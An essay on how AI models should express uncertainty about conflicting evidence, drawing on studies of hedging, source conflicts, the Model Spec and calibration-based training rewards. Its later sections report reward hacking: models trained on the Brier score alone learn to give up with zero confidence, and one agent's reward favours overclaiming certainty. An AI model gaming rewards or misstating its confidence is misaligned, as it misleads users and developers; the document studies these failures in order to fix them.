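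The BBC experiment tested an article about a rise in unemployment to 3.9%. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" made the figure seem slightly more uncertain (*d* = 0.19) but did not significantly change trust in it or in the statisticians. Writing "an estimated 3.9%" did not make the figure seem significantly more uncertain, and readers in the online experiments had also largely missed the words "estimated" and "around". These small hedges seem not to reduce trust because they convey so little uncertainty.

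For *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues told 10,519 people in 12 countries, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" slightly lowered trust in the number and did not affect trust in its source, while a vague statement of uncertainty could lower both. In a second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, a range also had little effect on trust when the figures were forecasts.

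The vague statement may have reduced trust because it left out the size of the possible error, rather than because it used words. Readers may have imagined something worse than the actual range. A fairer comparison would be a sentence that gives the size, such as "It could be 5% higher or lower." In the second experiment, some readers saw a range four times as wide as others did, but they did not find the number significantly more uncertain. People may therefore learn from a range that an estimate is uncertain but not how uncertain, so an assistant may need to explain what the range means for the decision at hand.

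### Telling readers that the evidence is weak

These experiments all concern uncertainty about a single number. Kerr and colleagues call this direct uncertainty, as opposed to indirect uncertainty, which is about the evidence behind the number. With messy evidence the uncertainty is often indirect, for example when a trial has lost half its patients, so the reassuring results about ranges may not apply.

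Admitting this kind of uncertainty does reduce trust. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception* describes two randomised trials of telling people how good the evidence about COVID-19 was. According to the summary in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025), people who were told nothing about quality tended to assume that it was high. Learning that it was low reduced people's trust, their belief that the measure worked and their willingness to adopt it. Those reactions are reasonable, and an assistant that left out a low rating would keep people's trust by letting them assume the evidence was better than it was.

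Holst and colleagues tested whether the choice of words helps people understand weak evidence. Adults in the United States and Norway read a summary of a trial of whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. The summary described the overall uncertainty in GRADE's terms, in plain language or not at all. The table shows how many people correctly understood how uncertain the benefit was, in groups of 71 to 99:

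| Wording | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit statement | 21% | 42% |
| GRADE language | 33% | 42% |
| Plain language | 37% | 53% |

The evidence that plain language works better than GRADE language is weak, although Holst and colleagues conclude that only plain language helped. On a related question, whether enough is known to be sure, plain language roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer (odds ratio 2.05, interval 1.17 to 3.57). The result for GRADE language (odds ratio 1.34, interval 0.79 to 2.28) is compatible with no benefit and with a benefit as large as that of plain language. It is clearer that many people misunderstood even the best wording.

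Half of the summaries also included a margin of error. Between 21% and 36% of the people who saw one correctly understood how precise the estimate was, compared with at most 4% of those who did not. This comparison overstates how much the margin of error helped, because the other groups had no way of knowing the precision. Most people who saw a margin of error still got the question wrong.

Education may affect how readers respond to uncertainty. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes small focus groups in which women discussed a graph of the benefits of breast screening. A confidence interval confused less-educated women and reduced their trust, while more-educated women generally wanted patients to see it. In other studies in the review, 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8% to 20%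 took it as the opposite. In van der Bles and colleagues' experiment on migration figures, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less overall, but adding uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else.

### When the answer comes from an AI

An assistant's wording can also affect whether people act on its mistakes. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) measured two gaps between models and their users. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answer and the model's own confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence.

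An assistant's wording should distinguish the answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely, so that users know which to check. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 75 right. It calls 70 answers "very likely", and 63 of those are right. It says it is unsure of the other 30, and 12 of those are right. A user who checks only the 30 unsure answers can catch 18 of the 25 errors. If the assistant had hedged all 100 answers equally, the user would have had to check all of them or guess which were wrong.

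People respond to how certain an AI system says it is, though perhaps not strongly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI system. They were more confident in their decisions when the system was more certain, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Explaining the system's uncertainty did not measurably change their overall confidence. They were also more confident after correct advice than after incorrect advice, but by an even smaller margin.

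Wording that signals how certain an answer is helps readers only if the signal is accurate. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites earlier research in which models answering in English were less accurate when they used expressions of certainty. A user who relied more on the answers that sounded certain would have made more mistakes.

Reliable expressions of uncertainty can increase trust, satisfaction and accuracy, according to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), which cites an experiment by Kim and others (2024) and another by Xu and others (2025). Xu and others found that trust rose when the AI expressed a medium level of uncertainty, so users do not always prefer the most confident answer.

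When trust and good decisions conflict, AI assistants should prioritise good decisions. In the puzzle experiment, people rated the AI lower when it sent the detailed, hedged messages that helped them catch its mistakes.

### Is an uncertain answer useless?

Someone choosing a treatment may complain that "the evidence is very uncertain" does not help, but a longer list of doubts may not help either. *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public* warns that too much information can lead people to rely on rules of thumb instead of the evidence, so writers have to select the uncertainties that matter most to patients.

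Intelligence analysts write for officials who must act before the facts are in. Under ODNI's standards, they must not avoid a difficult judgement just to reduce the risk of being wrong. They should give a judgement, explain what makes it uncertain and, where appropriate, say what new information would change it. Such an answer could help a patient even when the evidence is poor: "The drug may help a little, but the only trial was small. A larger one is due next year, so if your symptoms are mild, you could wait."

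Unnecessary hedges also do harm, because they weaken beliefs that the evidence supports. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow IPCC authors to state a finding as fact when the evidence for it is overwhelming. Budescu's results suggest why an assistant should do the same. If it wrote that streptokinase "very likely" reduces deaths after a heart attack, many readers would take the chance to be well below 90%, and they would be less accurately informed than if it had stated the finding plainly.

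## What should a good answer contain?

An assistant has to decide what to include in an answer as well as how to express certainty. When studies disagree, it can give a verdict, or it can describe the dispute and let the reader judge. There are serious arguments for both. A third approach is to choose between them based on the kind of disagreement.

### Give a verdict or describe the dispute?

A good answer should contain a verdict, because the person asking may have a decision to make. If someone deciding whether to buy a sleep aid gets only a list of four trial results, she has to combine them herself. She will probably count the trials for and against, a method that Cochrane's handbook calls unacceptable. A verdict such as "it may add a few minutes of sleep" is also easier to correct than "opinions differ", because a new trial could show that it is wrong.

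One argument against giving a verdict is that it hides the choices behind it. A reader who saw only one of the 29 football analyses would not have known that other competent analysts had reached different conclusions. An assistant also answers many people, so one doubtful choice could mislead all of them in the same direction. Another concern is that a verdict could weaken readers' independence. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes forming opinions as "a core part of human autonomy" and forbids the assistant to steer users towards an agenda of its own.

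This second argument, for withholding a verdict, is strong for questions of value. It is weaker for questions of fact, because an assistant that does so still chooses which studies to mention and how to describe them. Those choices can also lead the reader to a conclusion, and they are harder to notice and challenge than a stated verdict.

### Matching the answer to the disagreement

The third approach has had the most thorough testing. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, collected 458 questions and the Google results for each, about nine per question. Two annotators independently labelled why the results differed, if they did, and then settled their disagreements, and a third checked the label. For each type of conflict, Cattan and colleagues specified the answer they expected:

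| Why the sources differ | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| They don't really differ | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without alternatives or doubts |
| Several answers are right | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the answers without presenting them as a debate |
| Opinions or research results conflict | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Describe the debate and summarise each side neutrally |
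| Some sources are out of date | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Give the newest answer, and mention older ones if useful |
| Some sources are wrong | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the wrong sources and answer from reliable ones |

The Titanic question shows why the type matters. The ship left Southampton on 10 April 1912 and anchored off Ireland on 11 April. One search result gives the first date and another mentions the second, so a cautious assistant might report that the sources disagree, when both are right and only one answers the question.

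Cattan and colleagues then had models write answers from the search results. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its reasoning mode, did best with an ordinary prompt. When a question had a single correct answer, the model included it 90.8% of the time, but it handled the conflict as expected on only 68.3% of all questions. The table shows how often it did so for each type with the ordinary prompt, when it had to predict the type before answering, and when the researchers told it the correct type.

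| Why the sources differ | Ordinary prompt | Model predicts the type | Model knows the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't really differ | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Several answers are right | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Some sources are outdated or wrong | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Opinions or research results conflict | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

Real disputes were by far the hardest. Cattan and colleagues read 40 of the failed answers and found that the model often gave only one side of a dispute, or gave both but strongly favoured one. Yet when the sources agreed, or some were merely out of date, it frequently expressed doubt or listed several possible answers. A general instruction to be more cautious, or more decisive, would therefore help with one of these faults and probably worsen the other.

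Telling the models the type raised the share of answers in the expected form by an average of about 24 percentage points across six model set-ups. This suggests that the models could write suitable answers but often failed to identify which kind was needed. The grader, a model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with human judgements on 89 of 100 sampled answers. It checked whether answers followed Cattan and colleagues' rules, but nobody tested whether such answers left readers better informed.

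Newer models still have difficulty recognising the type of conflict. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the labelling test on 406 of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right type 70.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but letting the newer model reason for longer lowered its score to 66.7%. The paper also tested cheaper models that choose between fixed options instead of writing text. In one experiment, such a model first had to classify whether all the answers to a question could be correct. It chose yes too often and labelled 89 of 102 real disputes as cases with several right answers. An assistant that made this mistake would present opposing views as compatible.

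The annotators found only five questions on which some of the search results were wrong, so Khatri and colleagues also added false sources, one at a time, to sources that agreed. The cheaper models' labels revealed a planted source less reliably than an ordinary language model's. But the probabilities behind those labels differed between planted and clean sources, so they could serve as a warning even when the label was wrong.

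### A research dispute is not a clash of opinions

The weakest part of Cattan and colleagues' scheme is its rule for real disputes, which prescribes a neutral summary for both "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" and "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?" A neutral summary suits the first question, which no experiment will settle. For the second, it could become a tally of studies for and against, which in the case of the streptokinase trials would have made an effective drug look doubtful.

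The fasting question has the same problem. One search result reports that a few small studies found weight loss and a reduced need for insulin. Another advises people with diabetes against fasting. These may not conflict, because the first is a research finding and the second is advice, perhaps given for safety. Presenting them as two opinions would hide the most useful point, that the evidence of benefit comes from small studies.

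The scheme would work better if that category were split in two. When research results conflict, the assistant should weigh them, give a verdict and say how certain it is, even if the verdict is that nobody can tell. When people want different things, it should describe the positions and leave the choice to the reader. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a response to the 2024 version of OpenAI's rules, similarly proposes that models separate empirical claims from value judgements. It calls "both sides" answers a common institutional habit that is not good enough when the stakes are high.

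Many questions need both a verdict on the facts and an explanation of why people could reasonably disagree about what to do. If someone asks whether the town should close a street to cars, the assistant can say how much traffic would move to the next street, then explain that residents who care most about quiet have reason to support the closure and those who depend on driving have reason to oppose it.

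### What OpenAI asks of its models

The *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) also makes the answer depend on the question. The assistant should answer factual questions from reliable evidence and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On most moral questions it should give context without taking a stance, but it should state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. When a topic has several perspectives, it should present the best arguments for each and give them attention in proportion to their "level of acceptance and evidential support".

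Acceptance and evidence can conflict, and the rule doesn't specify which an assistant should follow. Streptokinase had strong evidence for years before doctors widely recognised its value. An assistant that followed acceptance would have repeated the doctors' mistake, but one that followed its own reading of the evidence might also promote treatments that experts had good reason to doubt. When acceptance and evidence conflict, an honest answer would report both: "The trials taken together favour the drug, but most doctors do not yet use it."

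One of OpenAI's own examples falls short of the rule. The sample answer to a question about whether taxes on the wealthy should rise says that higher taxes can raise revenue for public services and that, according to opponents, they could discourage investment. It then says the choice involves balancing revenue, economic impact and "societal values regarding fairness and efficiency".

The answer rightly leaves the reader to judge what is fair. But how much money a tax raises and how much it reduces investment are partly questions of fact, and the answer omits how strong the evidence is on either.

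The *Model Spec* also warns against "false neutrality or excessive qualifications", but only where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. If asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the assistant should say yes rather than call the issue complex. This rule doesn't cover a respectable minority view with weaker evidence, so the assistant has to fall back on the rule about proportion in that case.

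The *Model Spec* says the assistant should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. The greater the doubt and the possible harm, the more explicit the assistant should be. The document ranks answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking suits questions with a known answer. For the sleep aid, any confident answer would misstate the evidence, so a hedged answer is the best one available.

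By default, the assistant should also avoid putting percentages or confidence intervals on its own uncertainty. This is in tension with van der Bles and colleagues' finding that a numerical range reduces trust less than a vague warning does. But the *Model Spec* allows ranges for uncertain quantities, such as the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age, so an assistant could still give a range for minutes of sleep.

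OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the December 2025 revision mainly concerned teenagers, while the 18 August 2026 revision clarified how assistants should treat false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The change about premises matters for messy evidence because a question such as "Why does this sleep aid work so well?" can lead an assistant to invent a mechanism. A good answer would first point out that the trials don't show that it works well.

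Models do not always follow the rules written for them. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models with 596 short prompts on 225 parts of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. They report improvement in several areas, including honesty and transparency. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, also graded the responses. The overall rates cover everything in the Model Spec that concerns text, including whether a bot that must reply with a single haiku does so. The test used fewer than three prompts per part on average, all of them simple everyday requests, so it gives little idea of how these models would handle four conflicting trials.

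### False balance

An answer can mislead by hiding a real dispute or by suggesting one where the evidence is lopsided. A familiar example of the second is a news report that gives equal time to a climate scientist and to someone who denies that people are warming the planet. Cheon (2026) points out in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* that science communication researchers have long warned that such coverage makes the public less aware of the scientific consensus.

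Weight-of-evidence reporting is the usual remedy for false balance. The writer may still describe the minority view, but tells readers where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies, and why. This statement matters more than how many words each side gets. An answer about whether vaccines cause autism could spend most of its length on where the claim came from and what was wrong with it without creating false balance, as long as readers learn that the claim is wrong. An answer that gave the claim only one sentence, "some researchers disagree", could mislead more if it didn't explain where the evidence lies.

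An assistant can't judge the weight of evidence by counting the pages its search returns. Scientists rely partly on a skill that *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) describes as knowing what *not* to read, which lets them set fringe work aside without much deliberation. A model that has only the text may struggle to tell a fringe paper from any other. Fringe work is occasionally right, so an assistant that sets a study aside should give a reason readers can check, such as "that study had no comparison group". If it says only "experts reject that study", readers have to take the verdict on trust.

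Cheon found that three small open models from 2024 did not resort to false balance when users voiced doubts about climate change, vaccines or evolution, even though models tend to agree with the people they talk to. The study collected 135,000 responses to questions that expressed different levels of scepticism, from none to strong. On climate change, Llama 3.1 8B used almost three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical as when the user was neutral.

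The same model was not as firm on every subject. When users were sceptical about vaccines, it used slightly less assertive language to rebut myths about them. In conversations about climate change, five turns of growing scepticism weakened its statements of fact, though its corrections of myths grew stronger. Cheon mostly measured how often certain kinds of phrase appeared, which is a rough guide to what a reader would take away. Current assistants may also behave differently.

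### Hedging everything

An assistant can also avoid error by hedging every claim, but then a user can't tell that the streptokinase result is solid and the sleep aid result is not.

The *Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks why one company wants to buy another when neither has explained. Stating a reason as fact breaks the rules, but so does replying that it is hard to say and all just speculation. A good answer gives the reasons in news reports, identifies them as reports, and adds that neither company has confirmed them. This answer expresses as much doubt as the evasive reply, but the reader learns what is uncertain.

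A hedge that would fit any answer probably isn't helping. "The only trial lost half its patients" is more useful than "more research is needed", which is true of almost every treatment, because it applies to very few and gives the reader a reason to be careful. The assistant can also leave out a hedge if removing it wouldn't change what a sensible reader believes or does.

Users find hedges irritating, which gives developers a reason to remove them. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary "caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". Reducing both is the right aim. But a caveat can interrupt a conversation and still be the most important part of the answer, so a developer who goes by users' complaints could easily remove too many.

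### Pointing to the conflict

A more useful hedge names the passages that cause the doubt. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025; final version July 2026) presents a method for this called CLUE. It is designed for a model that reads a claim with two or three pieces of evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither.

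First, it measures how uncertain the model is, using the probabilities *P* that the model assigns to the three verdicts:

*u* = −Σ *P* ln *P*.

*u* is zero if the model puts all its probability on one verdict, and ln 3, or about 1.10, if it splits the probability equally among the three verdicts. Probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% give 0.94, which is close to maximum uncertainty.

Next, CLUE looks for the phrases behind the verdict. It uses the model's attention weights, which govern how strongly each word affects the processing of the others, to find pairs of closely linked phrases in the claim and the evidence. A second model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. Finally, the first model receives the three most important pairs and explains how they affect its confidence. In one version, CLUE also reduces the model's attention to all other words while the model writes this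 explanation.

Suppose someone claims that a new bus lane has made journeys faster. One article reports that average journey times fell by four minutes, and another quotes passengers who noticed no change. An ordinary model might reply that it is 60% confident. With CLUE, the explanation should mention the four-minute drop and the passengers' impressions, so the reader can see that one source measured the journeys and the other did not.

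Sun and colleagues tested whether the explanations reflected what made the models unsure. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the text and checked whether the explanations were more likely to mention the words that had changed the model's uncertainty. CLUE improved the correlation for the three main models, but it was still weak. It ranged from 0.005 to 0.10 with CLUE, compared with −0.13 to −0.03 with an ordinary prompt that asked for conflicting passages.

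The human ratings also show at most a modest preference for CLUE's explanations on helpfulness, and almost none on overall quality. Twelve people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims. They put one of CLUE's first for helpfulness 73% of the time, against 28% for the ordinary prompt. For overall quality, the figures were 68% and 33%. But two of the three explanations came from versions of CLUE, and the percentages seem to count both together, so random ranking would put one of CLUE's first 67% of the time. The raters also often disagreed with one another.

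CLUE explains the model's uncertainty, which may differ from the uncertainty in the evidence. A model could be unsure because it misread a clear passage, and a faithful explanation of its uncertainty would then describe a conflict that isn't in the evidence. Naming the conflicting passages is still a good idea, and an assistant can do it without CLUE, as long as it checks that the passages really conflict.

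### Three answers about the sleep aid

Suppose a user asks whether the sleep aid from the four invented trials works. This answer is falsely tidy:

> Yes. Clinical trials show that this sleep aid adds about 11 minutes of sleep a night. It calms the nervous system, which helps most people fall asleep faster.

Answering "yes" treats low-certainty evidence as settled. The 11-minute gain is one of two defensible averages, and its interval includes zero. The trials measured how long people slept. They didn't test how quickly people fell asleep or whether the pill calms the nervous system, and an average gain doesn't show what happened to most people.

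An evasive answer avoids all those errors:

> Some studies of this sleep aid have found a benefit and others have not, and results may vary from person to person. More research is needed, so you may want to ask a doctor.

Nearly every word of this answer would fit any other pill. It counts each trial equally, whatever its size. "Results may vary from person to person" treats a difference between trials as a difference between people, which the trial averages cannot show. A doctor could help with the user's insomnia, but would have only the same four trials to answer this question.

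A good answer takes a position and shows what it rests on:

> This sleep aid may add only a few minutes of sleep a night, but the evidence is weak. Two larger trials found gains of 0 and 4 minutes over a placebo, and two smaller ones found gains of 20 and 30. The larger trials are probably the better guide, because small trials with disappointing results often go unpublished. But people in the small trials may have taken the pill more carefully, in which case the bigger gains could be real. Four trials are too few to tell which explanation is right. This answer would change if a large trial made sure that people took the pill properly and still found a gain of at least ten minutes.

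| Words in the answer | What they give the reader |
|---|---|
| "may add only a few minutes" | The best estimate, with GRADE's word for low certainty |
| "the evidence is weak" | The certainty in plain language, as a fact about the evidence and not about the assistant |
| "0 and 4 minutes", "20 and 30" | The disagreement itself, with enough detail to check the estimate |
| "often go unpublished", "more carefully" | Two possible reasons why the trials differ, neither presented as established |
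| "Four trials are too few to tell" | What is missing |
| "If a large trial" | What would change the conclusion |

The opening estimate is debatable. It is based on the two larger trials, which together found a gain of about 2 minutes, while a reviewer who preferred the random-effects average would have started with 11 minutes. The answer includes the reason for trusting the larger trials and lists all four results, so a reader who rejects that reason can draw her own conclusion. This addresses much of the objection to giving verdicts, because she can see the main choice behind this one.

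If the trials had not reported side effects, the assistant should also say so, since a few extra minutes of sleep would not justify much risk. A researcher might also want both averages and their intervals. When the details are extensive, the *Model Spec* recommends giving the key points first and a fuller account on request.

For a user in a hurry, two sentences are enough:

> It may add only a few minutes of sleep a night, but the evidence is weak. Two small trials found gains of 20 and 30 minutes, but two larger ones found almost none.

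This version keeps the estimate, the certainty and the disagreement. It leaves out the possible reasons, the missing evidence and what would change the conclusion, which matter less to someone standing in a pharmacy. It has 33 words, five fewer than the evasive answer. If there is room for only one sentence, the assistant should keep the first, because the second describes the trials but leaves the user to work out what they mean for her.

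## How can training reward faithful reports of uncertainty?

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply. A model that is only 10% sure of an answer can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from "I don't know", so guessing is the better strategy whenever it has any chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave a little, but under its grading instructions that reply could still score lower than an answer containing factual errors. Developers choose and adjust models partly by such scores, so a model that guesses when unsure can beat an equally knowledgeable one that admits doubt.

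Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to charge for mistakes and to state the charge in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold that the examiner chooses. A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering. This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which is a slip.) A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should not.

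Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 obscure factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if each wrong answer subtracts one point, it scores about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores about −5.

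They also tested whether stating the penalty would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers twice, compares its two answers and says "I don't know" if they disagree. The table shows average scores per question:

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | The same, with the safeguard | Score when told that an error costs 1 point | The same, with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
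| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard looks harmful under the usual scoring and helpful under scoring that penalizes errors. Most of this difference comes from the penalty itself, because the safeguard also helped when errors lost a point but the models hadn't been told. Telling them the rule separately raised all four models' scores, even without the safeguard. But they did not adjust enough. When an error lost three or nine points, every model without the safeguard scored below zero, so it would have done better by never answering.

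Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people who use an assistant rarely state a threshold. A developer could train with one fixed penalty, but according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), each fixed penalty teaches a model only one threshold. A threshold also determines only whether the model answers. An assistant summarising four conflicting trials has to answer and say how sure it is, and rewarding that requires a different kind of score.

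### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score is the squared distance between a stated probability and what happened, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. If the true probability of being right is *p* and the model states *q*, its expected loss is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The model cannot change the second term by choosing a different *q*. The first term is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true probability. This property makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

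Suppose a model has a 55% chance of being right. Its expected squared-error loss is 0.45² + 0.2475 = 0.45 if it claims certainty, but 0.2475 if it states 55%.

A reward that looks similar can encourage unfaithful reports. *SEVA* (2026) describes a fact-checking AI agent whose reward includes a "calibration term". The agent gains 0.15 times its stated confidence, *q*, when it is right and loses 0.10 times *q* when it is wrong. If its probability of being right is *p*, its expected reward from this term is *q* × (0.25*p* − 0.10). When *p* is above 40%, that amount grows with *q*, so an agent with a 55% chance of being right earns most from this term by claiming complete certainty. When *p* is below 40%, the agent earns most by claiming zero confidence.

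### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence together

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The usual score for factual or mathematical questions is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which rewards guessing just as an exam does. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* after each answer and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward:

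*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

A model that has probability *p* of being right and reports it honestly receives an average reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model should give the answer most likely to be right and state its real confidence in it. An answer with a 55% chance of being right receives 0.30 on average if the model states 55% confidence, and 0.10 if it states 100%.

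For their main test, Damani and colleagues took questions from HotpotQA, which normally require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one, both or neither of those paragraphs. Each question still came with eight paragraphs, so the model could not tell from the amount of text whether anything was missing. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 of these questions, then tested it on similar ones and on six other sets of questions, including trivia, science and mathematics.

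The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error. To calculate the error, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, so a perfect score is zero.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA error | Accuracy on other sets | Error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
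| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on the questions it was trained for and lost almost no accuracy. Its advantage over a second model was less clear when Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead. Both methods had a calibration error of 0.10 on mathematics, and the second model was better at separating right from wrong answers.

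The reward reduced error much more than instructions did. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without that step. But its error on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

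### Giving up on purpose

The reward for right answers is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating a confidence of zero. If a model honestly reports its probability *p* of being right, its expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when the answer is certain to be wrong.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that models learn to do this. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the HotpotQA questions with paragraphs missing, using several rewards. These are the shares of questions it then answered correctly:

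| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers minus the Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As the third row shows, doubling the Brier term is enough to discourage the model from trying hard questions. The expected reward becomes *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), or *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below one half, so the model does better by answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. This reward did little damage on one set of mathematics problems but destroyed accuracy on another, so a developer who tested it on only the first set would have missed the failure.

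Tan and colleagues also prove that the exam with penalties and RLCR belong to one family of rewards. If the exam is set at every threshold from 0 to 1, a model that states 55% counts as answering at every threshold below 0.55 and abstaining at the rest. Adding up its scores with positive weights gives a reward that encourages both effort and honesty. With weights of 2(1 − *t*), a right answer at confidence *q* earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one loses *q*², which is the RLCR reward. A developer who cares more about some thresholds can change the weights without making it better for the model to give up.

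### Scoring a text by what readers learn from it

A paragraph makes many claims and expresses confidence in words, so a single number at the end is not enough. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, scored whole paragraphs by the forecasts that readers made from them. Their method has two stages:

1. The model writes many paragraphs on the same subject. Another model summarises them, turning the frequency of each claim into a statement of confidence. If 90% of the paragraphs name one band as the winner of a prize, the summary expresses about 90% confidence in it. The first model then learns to write such summaries directly.
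2. The model writes a paragraph on a subject, and a reader uses it to answer a related question by giving a probability to each possible answer. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

If a paragraph leads the reader to give the right band a 60% chance, the reward is ln 0.6, or −0.51. If it confidently names the wrong band and the reader gives the right one only a 1% chance, the reward is −4.6. Writing something absurd with zero confidence does not help, because the reader learns nothing about the right answer.

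Band and colleagues used models as readers during training because people would have been too slow, then tested the trained model on people as well. Readers' forecasts were much better calibrated with its text than with text from a similar model trained only for factual accuracy, and at least as accurate. The researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew, so the experiment does not show how the text would affect people with opinions of their own. The model's prose was also awkward, with a biography of a racing-car designer including the phrase "I also think with 50% likelihood".

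Later methods deal with smaller units of text. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to attach a confidence number to each sentence, and *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains models to estimate confidence claim by claim. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) rewrites a response until its hedges convey the confidence the model should have. It chooses hedges from a list that rates how much confidence each one conveys, but those ratings came from language models rather than people. Budescu's volunteers read "very likely" as much less certain than the writers intended, so developers should check the list against human readers before training assistants with it.

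### Grading with a list of criteria

A rubric can cover parts of an answer that a probability leaves out, such as whether it explains why trials disagree. The best-known example in medicine is HealthBench. According to *Medmarks* (2026), it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 doctors, and one of its seven themes is responding under uncertainty. A model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the answer gains or loses points for each one depending on whether it describes good or bad content. The score is the total divided by the most points an answer could earn.

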